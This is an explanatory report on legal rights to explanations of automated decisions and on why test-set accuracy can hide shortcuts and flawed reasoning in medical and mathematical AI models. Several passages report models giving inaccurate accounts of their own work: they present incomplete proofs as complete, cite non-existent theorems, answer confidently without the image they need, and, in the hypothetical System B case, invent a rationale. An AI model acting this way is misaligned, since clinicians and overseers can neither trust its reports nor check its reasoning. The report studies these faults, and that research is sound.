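Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

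The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is the leading ruling on what that phrase means. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman a contract for 10 euros a month because the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her as a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information that suggested her credit standing was very good. It added only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight.

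The court held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The company must explain this in a form she can understand, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests that the company could tell her how much different data would have changed the result. Huang and Grote's analysis shows a weakness in this suggestion, because the company would choose which changes to describe. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

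The ruling requires a faithful explanation but not a justification, so Dun & Bradstreet would not have to show that its method was a good way to predict whether someone will pay a phone bill. People normally use the Article 15 right after a decision, although other articles oblige organisations to give general information about the logic when they collect the data. Article 22 does not cover a doctor who considers a system's advice and makes the decision personally.

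Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* goes further by including decisions in which people take part. It covers decisions based on the output of certain "high-risk" systems, including those that screen job applicants, score credit or sort emergency patients. Someone who suffers a significant adverse effect can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Springlex's *Recital 171 Right to explanation of decision* (2024) reproduces the accompanying statement of purpose, under which the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. This right also applies after a decision. Of these laws, it is the closest to Buijsman's position because the organisation has to account for the whole decision, but its wording does not require the main elements to be good reasons.

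Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, kept that date for Article 86 but postponed the rules that classify these systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027. Read literally, the Act already gives people a right to explanations about high-risk systems, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are not yet in force. It is therefore uncertain whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will generally come under the Act only if their design changes significantly, so an unchanged credit model could stay outside it for years. Public authorities, however, must make their systems comply by August 2030.

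American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse-action notice that either states the specific principal reasons or explains how to obtain them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

Under the official commentary on Regulation B, lenders must explain a decision after making it but do not have to justify it. They must disclose the actual reason even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness, and the commentary gives the age of a car as an example. It also advises that disclosing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. Lenders may choose the reasons in different ways. For example, they may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants or for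 those who only just passed. Two lenders with the same scoring system could therefore give the same person different reasons.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers the reasons behind software's recommendations before the product reaches the market. Federal law exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the software must let them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. In its January 2026 guidance on clinical decision support software, the FDA says that to meet this condition, developers should describe in plain language the software's logic, the data behind it and the results of validation.

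This condition comes closer to requiring a justification than the other laws do, because a doctor has to be able to judge whether the recommendation is right for the patient. A developer whose software fails the condition can still seek permission to sell it as a medical device, with evidence that it is safe and effective. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for the exemption, however well it explains its recommendations. The condition concerns what the software is meant to let doctors do, so a product can meet it even if busy doctors accept the advice without checking it, as the recruiters with the more accurate assistant seem to have done.

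## What test-set accuracy fails to show

Supporters of all four views start from a score on held-back cases, but they disagree partly about what a hospital can conclude from it. The hospital wants to know how often a system will be right about the hospital's future patients. A test score predicts this only under certain conditions, and some violations of those conditions are much easier to detect than others.

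### When a score predicts performance in use

The future cases must come from the same distribution as the test cases. This means that each kind of case turns up as often as it did in the test, and that the same features still point to the same answers. The test must also contain enough cases, and none of them may have influenced the training. If a system is right on a share p of n independent test cases, its long-run accuracy on such cases probably lies within

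p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The range within 1.96 standard errors of the measured accuracy contains the true accuracy in about 95 of 100 tests. For a score of 90 per cent, this margin is about six percentage points either way with 100 test cases and about two points with 1,000.

When these conditions hold, a hospital can predict how often a system will be right without knowing anything about its reasons. System B would keep giving good advice for as long as the hospital kept its X-ray routine. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a test-set score as a guarantee about aggregate performance on future data of the same kind. The guarantee does not cover every group of patients, so a system that is wrong about everyone with a condition that affects 2 per cent of patients can still score 98 per cent.

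### How the prediction fails

The population may change, as it did when researchers applied risk scores from Florida to defendants in Kentucky. Installing a system can also change the cases it receives. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. The test images had the same marks, so the shortcut raised the test score. But a clinic would use the network to help decide which lesions were suspicious, before anyone had marked them. More images from the same doctors would not have solved the problem. The doctors may have based their marks partly on things they knew about a patient that the photograph did not show, so a model would have to use the ink to get the best possible score.

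A model can also fail when the training data do not favour a shortcut. Many models may fit the data equally well, and the training procedure then picks one arbitrarily. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. They trained the same systems several times, varying only details such as the random seed, which determines a network's starting numbers. The resulting models had almost the same accuracy on held-back cases but behaved differently when the researchers changed the inputs or the population. This happened with photographs, medical images, language and patient records. A hospital that has tested a system therefore cannot assume that a retrained version with the same score will behave the same way elsewhere.

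*Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) gives a possible example from medicine. It compared two versions of an open model that answers questions about images, one trained further on medical text and the other on medical images with text. Both answered 63 of 100 radiology questions correctly. When the researchers replaced each image with a random one from the same test, the text-trained version changed 42 per cent of its answers and the image-trained version only 29 per cent. With 100 questions, chance could explain much of this difference. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) tested similar versions on 400 questions and found that neither was significantly more accurate, or more dependent on the image, than the original model.

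Test items can also leak into the training data. Language models are trained on text from the web, which may include published test questions with their answers. A model that has memorized an answer scores the same as one that works it out, but the memorized answer won't help with a new patient. The developers may not know which questions leaked.

### Networks that ignored a legal condition

Researchers can most easily see how a high score can hide a fault when they know the full correct rule. In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) wrote legal rules as formulas, generated artificial cases from them and trained neural networks on those cases.

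Their first rule came from a 1993 experiment by Trevor Bench-Capon. The rule grants a fictional benefit to pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital, if they meet six conditions. One condition sets the pension age at 60 for women and 65 for men. Another requires the visitor to live less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is an inpatient, and at least 50 miles away if the patient is an outpatient.

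The researchers first used ordinary test cases, in which an ineligible person could fail several conditions at once. They then built a harder test in which every ineligible person failed exactly one. Two further tests each varied a single condition, age or distance, while everyone met the other five. These are the average percentages of correct answers for the simplest network:

| Training cases | Ordinary test | One-failure test | Age test | Distance test |
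|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 99.0 | 72.4 | 52.1 | 50.1 |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.8 | 81.0 | 60.2 | 64.4 |
| 50,000 one-failure | 99.6 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.2 |

The first network scored 99 per cent on the ordinary test but did no better than chance on the distance condition. Ineligible people in the ordinary cases failed an average of 4.1 conditions, so the network could usually classify them correctly using the other conditions. Four of the six conditions were enough to classify 98.95 per cent of the cases correctly. Twenty times as much training data helped only a little. Training on cases that failed a single condition largely solved the problem, although the score on the ordinary test barely changed.

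Steging and colleagues found a similar flaw in networks trained on a real law, the Dutch rules on when someone must pay for damage. They expressed the rules as five conditions on ten yes-or-no facts, which allow 1,024 different cases. One condition is imputability, meaning that the act can be attributed to the person, for example because they were at fault. Networks trained on 500 cases, which covered about 35 per cent of the possible ones, decided 98 to 99 per cent of the cases in an ordinary test set correctly.

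The researchers then tested the networks on the 128 cases in which imputability alone decides the outcome. The condition holds in 112 of these cases, and the networks correctly required payment in them. In the other 16 it does not hold, so nobody has to pay. The researchers report that the networks wrongly required payment in 87.5 per cent of those 16 cases, but the accuracies they give for all 128, 91 to 94 per cent, imply an error rate of only about 50 to 75 per cent on those 16. Even at the lower rate, the networks would have failed to learn much of the condition.

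The ordinary test could not reveal this because it contained so few of the relevant cases. Half of that test consisted of cases without a duty to pay, drawn evenly from 912 possible ones. The 16 cases therefore made up about

0.5 × 16/912 ≈ 0.9 per cent

of the test, and a network could get all of them wrong and still score 99 per cent.

Steging and colleagues turn these experiments into a three-step method. Evaluators first measure ordinary accuracy and continue only if it is high enough. They then use expert knowledge to choose conditions that ought to matter, and build a test set for each. Finally, they compare the system's answers on these sets with the correct ones. The method works on any kind of model, and evaluators can use it without looking inside the system or asking it for reasons.

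Steging and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not specify how to construct the test sets. They could generate their own test sets from formulas, but a hospital has no formula for deciding who needs a bed. Experts would have to choose the conditions, find or invent patients who differ in only one of them, and agree on the right answer for each patient. Some combinations of measurements may be medically impossible, and a system's answers about such patients would reveal little.

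The method could still show the hospital that System B does not use important evidence, since its advice does not depend on a patient's breathing rate or urea level. But it would not show that the system relied on the note about the portable machine.

### Medical questions with the image removed

In medicine, researchers have run many such tests on models that answer multiple-choice questions about scans and photographs. One simple test withholds the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only language model on the text of a large chest X-ray test. On held-back questions, it outscored every leading image model they tried and beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. It could only have used patterns in the questions and answer options. Its score was a fair prediction of how it would do on more questions from the same source, but the model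 would be useless for reading a patient's X-ray.

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested six models on quizzes for doctors from two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA. The sixth model, DeepSeek-VL2, did poorly with or without images. These are the percentages of correct answers for the other five:

| Model | NEJM with image | NEJM without | JAMA with image | JAMA without |
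|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 84.8 | 74.9 |
| o3 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 84.8 | 82.7 |
| o4-mini | 75.9 | 66.5 | 80.5 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 37.3 | 69.9 | 68.9 |

A high score without the image does not always show a fault in the model, because the text may describe the patient's symptoms and test results in enough detail for a good doctor to answer from it too. Clinicians who assessed the quizzes judged that this was true of most JAMA questions. The JAMA scores are therefore weak evidence that a model can read medical images, but they don't show that it can't.

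The researchers then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Random guessing among the five options would score 20 per cent. GPT-5 scored 66.3 per cent with the image and 37.7 per cent without it, and the results for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were similar. GPT-4o scored only 3.4 per cent without the image because it often refused to answer, which is the safer response when the evidence is missing.

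To find out what the models were using to answer, Gu and colleagues changed the answer options. Reordering them lowered GPT-5's score without images from 37.7 to 32.0 per cent, a difference of ten questions, which is weak evidence on its own. Replacing all four wrong options with options from other questions lowered the score to 20 per cent, the level expected from guessing. GPT-5 had apparently been using familiar combinations of options, or remembering published questions. With the image, the same replacement raised its score from 66.3 to 90.9 per cent, because the wrong options became easier to rule out.

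In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3 to 51.7 per cent. The researchers read this as a sign that the models rely on learned pairings of images and answers. But a model that ignored the images would have repeated its old answers and been right on at most 16.7 per cent of the altered questions, so GPT-5 must have responded to many of the new images. The researchers acknowledge that the new images may also have been harder to interpret.

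Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached similar conclusions about newer models in a larger study, *MedQA-MM*. They combined six sets of medical image questions, 7,706 questions in all, and withheld different parts of each question. They tested GPT-5.4 in three sizes and open models from the MedGemma and Qwen families. Guessing would get about 22 per cent of the questions right.

| What the model received | Average of 13 open-model versions | GPT-5.4 |
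|---|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.6% | 73.3% |
| Question and options | 54.0% | 61.6% |
| Image and options | 43.8% | 52.3% |
| Options only | 29.7% | 32.1% |

GPT-5.4 did better than the open models both with and without the image, so its higher overall score does not by itself show that it is better at reading images. The 61.6 per cent figure does not measure cheating either, because some questions contain enough clinical detail to be answered from the text.

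The scores from the options alone are harder to defend, because a doctor could not diagnose a patient from a list of possible answers. One cue was length, since people who write exam questions often make the correct option longer and more specific than the others. In 306 questions of this kind, Wang and colleagues lengthened one or two of the wrong options and left everything else unchanged. Accuracy fell by an average of 6.6 percentage points across 17 model versions, and the models chose the lengthened options more often. GPT-5.4, the strongest model, lost only 1.8 points, which could be chance, so it seems to depend less on this cue. Some of the edits may also have made a wrong option more believable.

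Wang and colleagues built a set of 1,000 questions with fewer shortcuts. The models averaged 26.6 per cent with the full question, 5.2 per cent without the image and 12.3 per cent from the options alone. Scores below chance suggest that the selection favoured questions on which text-based guesses were wrong. The low score with the image also reflects flaws in the questions. Experts examined 70 errors and attributed 29 to the question or its data. A test built to remove shortcuts can therefore underestimate what a model can do.

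### Whether newer models do better

*Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 286 image questions from Poland's exams for medical specialists. On the 140 questions that depended mainly on the image, it scored 72 per cent with the image and 43 per cent without it. On the others, it scored 84 per cent with the image and 82 per cent without it. Guessing would give 20 per cent. The researchers also checked for memorisation by asking models to pick out a question's original wording from among paraphrases. They found little sign of it, though the GPT model in this check was a smaller one.

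Newer models seem to gain more from images on some tests. In *HumanVQA* (2026), which is not about medicine, GPT-6 Luna scored 88 per cent with the image and 54 per cent without it, while the much older GPT-4o-mini scored 72 and 55 per cent. The image therefore added about 34 points to the newer model's score and about 18 to the older one's.

Models rarely mention that an image needed to answer a question is missing. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) put 1,116 science questions to 28 recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models were right 36 per cent of the time with the images and 21 per cent without them. Only 9 per cent of their answers without images mentioned that necessary evidence was missing. In a hospital, a scan that failed to upload could therefore lead to a confident diagnosis instead of an error message.

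Training can make models less likely to answer questions that the image does not support. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) gave open models images that were blank or did not match the question. Before training, the models answered 45 to 88 per cent of the questions as if the image supported them. Training them to decline such questions reduced the rate to between 3 and 18 per cent. The trained models did worst with images from the right field but the wrong case, which a hospital might easily produce by mixing up two patients' scans.

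### Faults that tests can find unaided

Supporters of the accuracy view can point out that researchers found all these faults with better tests, and none by reading a system's reasons. Reading the reasons might even have hidden the fault that Asadi and colleagues exposed by withholding images. Without the images, the models still described visual findings in their written reasoning, and the researchers saw no noticeable difference between these descriptions and those written with an image present. A doctor reading them would probably have felt reassured.

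This is a strong argument for broader testing, and some tests can be run without suspecting a particular fault. A hospital can withhold each type of input, try the system on recent patients from another hospital, or reword a question without changing its meaning. McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026), in *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, tested small open models on 100 chest X-rays, half of them showing pneumonia. Even someone without medical training can see that the order of the answer options should not matter, but MedGemma was right on 56 per cent of the X-rays when "Pneumonia" came first and on 75 per cent when "No pneumonia" did.

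The wording of such a test can still affect its results. Developers often look for questions that need no image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 usually scored lower with this instruction than when they left the image out without saying so. A developer who used only the instruction would therefore underestimate how many questions the model could answer without the image.

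Other faults are hard to find unless testers know what to look for. The legal tests required someone to list the conditions in the law, and the researchers who lengthened the wrong options already suspected that length was a cue. Testing every combination of features soon becomes impractical, since 30 yes-or-no facts allow more than a billion cases.

A program can do part of the search by deleting one item at a time from each patient's record and noting when the advice changes. It would find System B's dependence on the note about the portable machine even if nobody had suspected it. It would also find many legitimate dependencies, such as those on age and urea, and a person would have to judge which dependencies were legitimate. The search is harder with images, where a shortcut such as ink around a mole is not a separate item that a program can delete.

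Stated reasons could help by suggesting what to test. If System B's stated reasons included the portable machine, the hospital could remove the note and confirm the fault in minutes. Someone would still need to know enough medicine to recognise the problem, as with the asthma patients.

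## How often correct answers come with sound reasons

A hospital might use a system's stated reasons to justify a decision to a patient or to check whether the system relies on shortcuts. Either way, it needs to know how often those reasons are sound. Test-set accuracy measures only the share of correct answers, so researchers have asked experts to grade the reasons. Their grades show whether the reasons are sound, but not whether they are faithful to how the system reached its decision.

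### Medical images

*Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of Multimodal GPT-4 Vision in Medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of this kind. The researchers gave GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images, 207 multiple-choice questions from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz for doctors. They told it to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and reason step by step to an answer.

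Nine physicians from different specialties answered the questions in their own fields, then read the official explanations and marked each part of GPT-4V's response as correct, partially correct or incorrect. GPT-4V answered 81.6 per cent of the questions correctly. The physicians answered 77.8 per cent correctly without reference works, a difference that was not statistically significant, and 95.2 per cent when they could look things up.

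The physicians found flaws in many of the rationales that accompanied GPT-4V's correct answers:

| Part of the rationale | Share of correct answers with a flaw in this part |
|---|---|
| Description of the image | 27.2% |
| Recall of medical knowledge | 8.9% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.4% |
| At least one of the three | 35.5% |

GPT-4V answered about 169 of the 207 questions correctly, but about 60 of those answers had a flawed rationale. It therefore gave a correct answer with sound reasons on about 109 questions, or 53 per cent of the total. A hospital that rejected every answer with a flawed rationale would have rejected those 60 correct answers.

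Some of the flaws were errors in reading the image. GPT-4V correctly identified a case of malignant syphilis but did not recognise that two skin lesions photographed from different angles had the same cause. A model can misread a picture and still choose the right answer because the text of the question narrows the options. Gu and colleagues later found that newer models could answer many questions from the same journal without any image. Other rationales were incomplete. In one answer about an abnormal pupil, GPT-4V chose correctly but gave no good reason to exclude a similar-looking condition with a very different cause.

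The figure of 35.5 per cent is imprecise. Some of the flaws may be slight, because a physician could mark a description as partially correct for missing a minor detail. Most of the rationales also had only one grader. For 34 questions in internal medicine, Jin and colleagues compared the grades of two physicians using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when graders agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Agreement was lowest, at 0.47, for the image descriptions, in which the physicians found the most flaws. It was 0.56 for the medical knowledge and 0.70 for the reasoning.

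The graders may also have missed some flaws. Physicians who had answered more questions correctly tended to find flaws in a larger share of the rationales. This suggests that weaker graders overlooked errors, although there were only nine physicians and each worked on a different specialty. Jin and colleagues did not grade the physicians' own reasoning, so nobody knows whether they would have done better.

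### The arthritis study

*Reasoning4Sciences* (Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues, June 2026), a survey of language models in research, cites a model that diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis with 95 per cent accuracy although 68 per cent of its reasoning was clinically incorrect. The figures come from *Right Prediction, Wrong Reasoning* (Maharana, Verma and colleagues, 2025) and rest on much less evidence than the survey suggests.

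Maharana and colleagues collected symptom questionnaires from 160 patients at a hospital in Bhubaneswar, India. They tested six language models on 60 of these patients, and the best model diagnosed about 95 per cent of them correctly. But 85 per cent of the patients in the full dataset had rheumatoid arthritis, so a program that gave everyone this diagnosis would have been right about 85 per cent of the time.

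Specialists graded the reasons for only ten patients, five with the disease and five without. They rated each rationale as correct, as having a minor flaw or as having a major flaw. These are the results for the two models that the researchers tested in four different arrangements:

| Arrangement | Gemini 2.0 Flash: right diagnosis | Gemini 2.0 Flash: correct reasons | GPT-4o: right diagnosis | GPT-4o: correct reasons |
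|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 90% | 10% | 90% | 40% |
| With records of earlier patients | 100% | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| With records and a second round of review | 90% | 10% | 90% | 20% |
| With records and a third round of review | 60% | 40% | 90% | 40% |

On average, the specialists rated 30 per cent of these rationales as fully correct. If minor flaws count as errors, the error rate is 70 per cent, close to the published 68 per cent. Each patient accounts for ten percentage points, so a result of 40 per cent has a margin of error of about 30 points either way. The study shows that these models often gave poor reasons, but it is too small to measure precisely how often.

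The title also claims more than the method can show. The researchers first asked the models for a diagnosis only. In a separate prompt, they then supplied a diagnosis and asked for reasons for and against it. Because the models were given the diagnosis before they wrote their reasons, those reasons are weak evidence of how they had reached a diagnosis themselves.

In one published example, the specialists rated Gemini's rationale as having a major flaw. A 45-year-old woman reported that her pain increased with activity and decreased with rest. Gemini counted this as evidence for rheumatoid arthritis, although the prompt stated that pain from the disease gets worse after rest and improves with activity. The patient's record was also confusing, since it gave joint pain and swelling as her main problem but marked both "no" in a later checklist. It included the doctor's final diagnosis, and Gemini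 cited a prior diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis as one of its reasons.

*Right Diagnoses For the Wrong Reasons* (Verma, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by the same team, tested six newer models on 50 new cases. Three clinicians independently graded the reasons. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave correct justifications in 36 cases, DeepSeek R1 in 28 and QwQ in 6. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in only 10, even though it is more advanced than Gemini 2.0 Flash.

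DeepSeek R1 had the highest diagnostic accuracy, 82 per cent. Of all the patients in the team's data, 84 per cent had rheumatoid arthritis, so if the proportion was similar among the 50 new cases, a program that always diagnosed it would have been slightly more accurate. These models may have lacked sound reasons partly because they could not diagnose the disease well from a questionnaire. The published summary does not separate the reasons given for right diagnoses from those given for wrong ones.

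Developers have since replaced all the models in these studies, so the results are not error rates for the models available to hospitals at the end of 2026. More recent tests often measure something other than whether a model's reasons are sound. For example, *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) tested recent models, including GPT-6 Luna, on examination questions and patient cases in the same specialty. It measured their accuracy and their calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Sim and Chen noted in *Critique of impure reason* (2025) that few studies examined the reasoning of medical language models.

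### A rubric for clinical reasoning

Graders can disagree because nobody has told them what counts as a flaw. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, September 2026, revised October 2026) suggests a set of rules. The rubric has seven domains: factual accuracy, the reasoning process, diagnostic reasoning, the handling of time and trends, the handling of uncertainty, safety, and communication. Graders give scores from 1 to 5, most of which have written descriptions.

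The reasoning domain has four parts: validity (the evidence supports each step), coherence (a reader can follow the steps), efficiency (there is no irrelevant material) and completeness (no critical step is missing). Jiang and colleagues want a correct answer with seriously invalid or incomplete reasoning to score poorly on the relevant parts.

System B's invented rationale for the 78-year-old woman with pneumonia shows how this could work. It correctly recommended admission, but on the grounds that her blood pressure was 82/50, when it was really 118/70. A grader might give these scores:

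| Part of the rubric | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 2 | The blood pressure is made up |
| Validity | 2 | Her record does not support the conclusion drawn from it |
| Coherence | 4 | The argument is easy to follow |
| Efficiency | 5 | It contains nothing irrelevant |
| Completeness | 1 | It omits her confusion, breathing rate and urea |
| Safety | 5 | She gets the hospital bed she needs |
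| Communication | 5 | A doctor would understand it at once |

The average for the four parts of the reasoning domain is 3. If only the four domains in this table apply, the overall average is (2 + 3 + 5 + 5) / 4 = 3.75 out of 5. A respectable overall average could hide a rationale that no doctor should accept. Jiang and colleagues recommend reporting the separate scores and treat the overall average as optional. They also add a warning flag for dangerous errors, and good scores elsewhere cannot cancel it. The flag would not help here, because admitting the woman is safe.

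Under the rubric, graders decide whether each inference is clinically defensible given the information the model had at the time. A step need not follow with certainty from the one before, because doctors often infer the most likely cause from incomplete evidence. Before seeing any responses, clinicians have to write down which findings matter in each case and which alternative arguments they would accept. The rubric provides a common vocabulary, but clinicians make most of the medical judgements when they write these lists.

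Nobody has yet tested whether different graders would give the same scores. Jiang and colleagues suggest starting with 10 to 20 cases, and note that a similar tool for assessing medical trainees achieved only fair to good agreement, even with trained examiners. They also warn that a high score is not evidence of how the model reached its answer.

### Why a proof is the clearest justification

Mathematicians have a much stricter standard. Each step of a proof must follow from axioms, established theorems or earlier steps, so if every step is valid, the conclusion must be true. A reader can therefore check the reasons without already knowing the answer, whereas the physicians who graded GPT-4V had the official answers in front of them.

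A correct answer without a proof may be a lucky guess from a pattern. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39. Someone who tested those 40 cases might conclude that it always does. But for n = 40 the result is 1,681, which is 41 × 41. If a test asked only about n = 20, this person would answer correctly for a bad reason, and nobody could tell from the score.

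Many tests of mathematical ability check only a final number, so they can't show whether the reasoning behind it is sound. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, therefore used the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a high-school competition that requires full proofs. At the time, leading models matched top students on competitions that ask only for numerical answers. The researchers gave six olympiad problems to 11 models, four times each. For each problem, two experienced olympiad mathematicians graded every solution out of 7, so a perfect total across the six problems was 42.

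Seven of the models scored below 5 per cent and produced one perfect solution between them in 168 attempts. The best model, an updated DeepSeek R1, scored 12.6 points, or 30 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.3 points.

Flawed logic was the most common error. Models skipped essential steps by calling them trivial, and generalized from patterns in small cases without proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro often cited theorems that do not exist. Students usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models almost always presented their attempts as complete solutions. Only two attempts, both by o3, included a statement that the model could not give a rigorous solution.

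### How far the gap in mathematics has closed

Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, tested the same models on both answers and proofs. One of their tests has 400 olympiad problems with short answers. Another, IMO-ProofBench, has 60 problems that require proofs, split equally between a basic set and an advanced set at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Human experts graded the proofs out of 7. The table gives the percentage of right answers and the percentage of available points for proofs:

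| Model | Short answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 60.8 | 29.0 | 3.8 |
| o3 | 61.1 | 54.8 | 20.5 |
| GPT-5 | 65.6 | 59.0 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2 | 55.2 | 17.6 |
| Grok 4 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 18.6 |
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO version) | 80.0 | 89.0 | 65.7 |

DeepSeek R1 and o3 were almost equally good at finding answers, but o3 earned nearly twice as many points for basic proofs. Grok 4 beat o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on answers but did worse than all three on basic proofs. Someone choosing among these models by their answers alone could easily have picked a worse prover.

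The columns cover different problems, so subtracting one from another does not give the share of right answers with bad reasons. GPT-5's 20 per cent partly reflects how hard the advanced problems are, and Gemini Deep Think scored higher on the basic proofs than on the short answers. Some proof scores may also be too high because the problems were familiar to the models. A version of Grok 4 with more computing power scored 76.2 per cent on problems from the 2025 US olympiad but 11.1 per cent on newly written ones.

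Scores on proofs then rose quickly, though unevenly. By March 2026, Wizwand's *Mathematical Proof on IMO-ProofBench* listed Aletheia at 91.9 per cent on the advanced set, Gemini 3 Deep Think at 76.7 per cent and GPT-5.2 Thinking at 35.7 per cent. On the short-answer test, LLM Stats' *IMO-AnswerBench* listed DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max at 89.8 per cent in June. The best proof scores had caught up with strong answer scores, although they came from different systems.

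The US olympiad results show a similar change. Enterprise DNA reported that GPT-5.4 scored 95.24 per cent on the 2026 problems, compared with the previous year's best of 30 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74.4 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47 per cent. A panel of three language models graded the 2026 answers instead of human experts, so the scores are not strictly comparable with those from 2025.

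The IMO provides better evidence, because its organisers have graded some systems' solutions themselves. In 2025, they gave Google's system 35 out of 42. OpenAI announced the same score for its own system, but the company had recruited former IMO medallists to grade it. Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first to score 42. Huawei also announced a perfect score. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) adds that RedNote submitted its solutions to the organisers for grading, that the companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and that the rules prohibited human help during the test. Only seven of the 666 students scored 42.

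The best systems had closed the gap at olympiad level within about 16 months. Research problems were still harder. In June 2026, mathematicians running a project called First Proof tested four systems on ten research problems and paid experts to grade the results. Scientific American reported in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five problems essentially correctly, and a system that combined it with other models solved six or seven. The systems also produced many wrong proofs and often failed to credit earlier work.

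A valid proof can still be a poor explanation for a human reader. After the 2025 IMO, its president said that graders had found most of Google's solutions easy to follow. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, a collection of reactions to the results, quotes a reader who thought one of Google's proofs was good but found OpenAI's proof of the same problem "impenetrable". Graders award marks for validity, so a system can get full marks for reasons that few people could follow.

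### What developers can reward in training

Petrov and colleagues trace some of the early failures to how developers trained the models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training increases the likelihood of the kinds of attempt that receive a reward. Developers usually rewarded a correct final answer, which the model had to put in a marked box for a program to find, so a lucky guess received the same reward as a proof.

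Models sometimes reasoned correctly but gave a wrong final answer because of their habit of putting answers in a box. One olympiad problem asked for every positive whole number k with a certain property. The model QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers have it, then gave only 2 as its final answer.

Developers can avoid this problem in mathematics by rewarding the proof itself. If the model writes in Lean, a proof checker can accept or reject each attempt. Epoch AI describes a test that works this way, with 100 private problems and no partial credit. Developers can also use the checker's result as a reward in training, since a guess earns nothing unless the model can prove it. For proofs in ordinary language, experts can write a marking scheme that others will mostly accept, though some solutions will still be borderline. The First Proof graders counted a proof as basically correct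 if its flaws were minor and easy to repair. Two of the scores are ranges because the graders were unsure about this threshold.

Rewarding a medical model for correct diagnoses has the same weakness as rewarding boxed answers. Rewarding sound reasons is harder because the evidence may be missing or disputed. Several diseases may fit a patient's symptoms, and doctors may disagree about which test to do next. Even if a later test confirms one diagnosis, a doctor may have had good reason to suspect another first.

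Models also disagree widely about the same patient. *RareLens* (2026) examined how different language models reasoned about people with possible rare diseases. When the models estimated a patient's risk, their rationales fell into about six lines of reasoning per case, and any two models followed the same one less than a quarter of the time. When they listed their five most likely diagnoses, the average overlap between two lists (the number of diagnoses on both lists divided by the number on either) was 0.18, so two lists typically shared only one or two diagnoses. Some of the lines of reasoning were presumably wrong, but several could have been reasonable.

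Researchers can create a standard for judging reasoning by asking experts to agree on one. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for 1,079 medical images in *M3CoTBench*. They interviewed clinicians at five hospitals and settled on four steps: identify the type of image, find the key visual features, draw a diagnostic conclusion and add any further analysis, such as treatment. Two language models drafted the steps for each image, then students and medical experts corrected them and discussed disagreements. The test measures how many of a model's reasoning steps match these reference steps.

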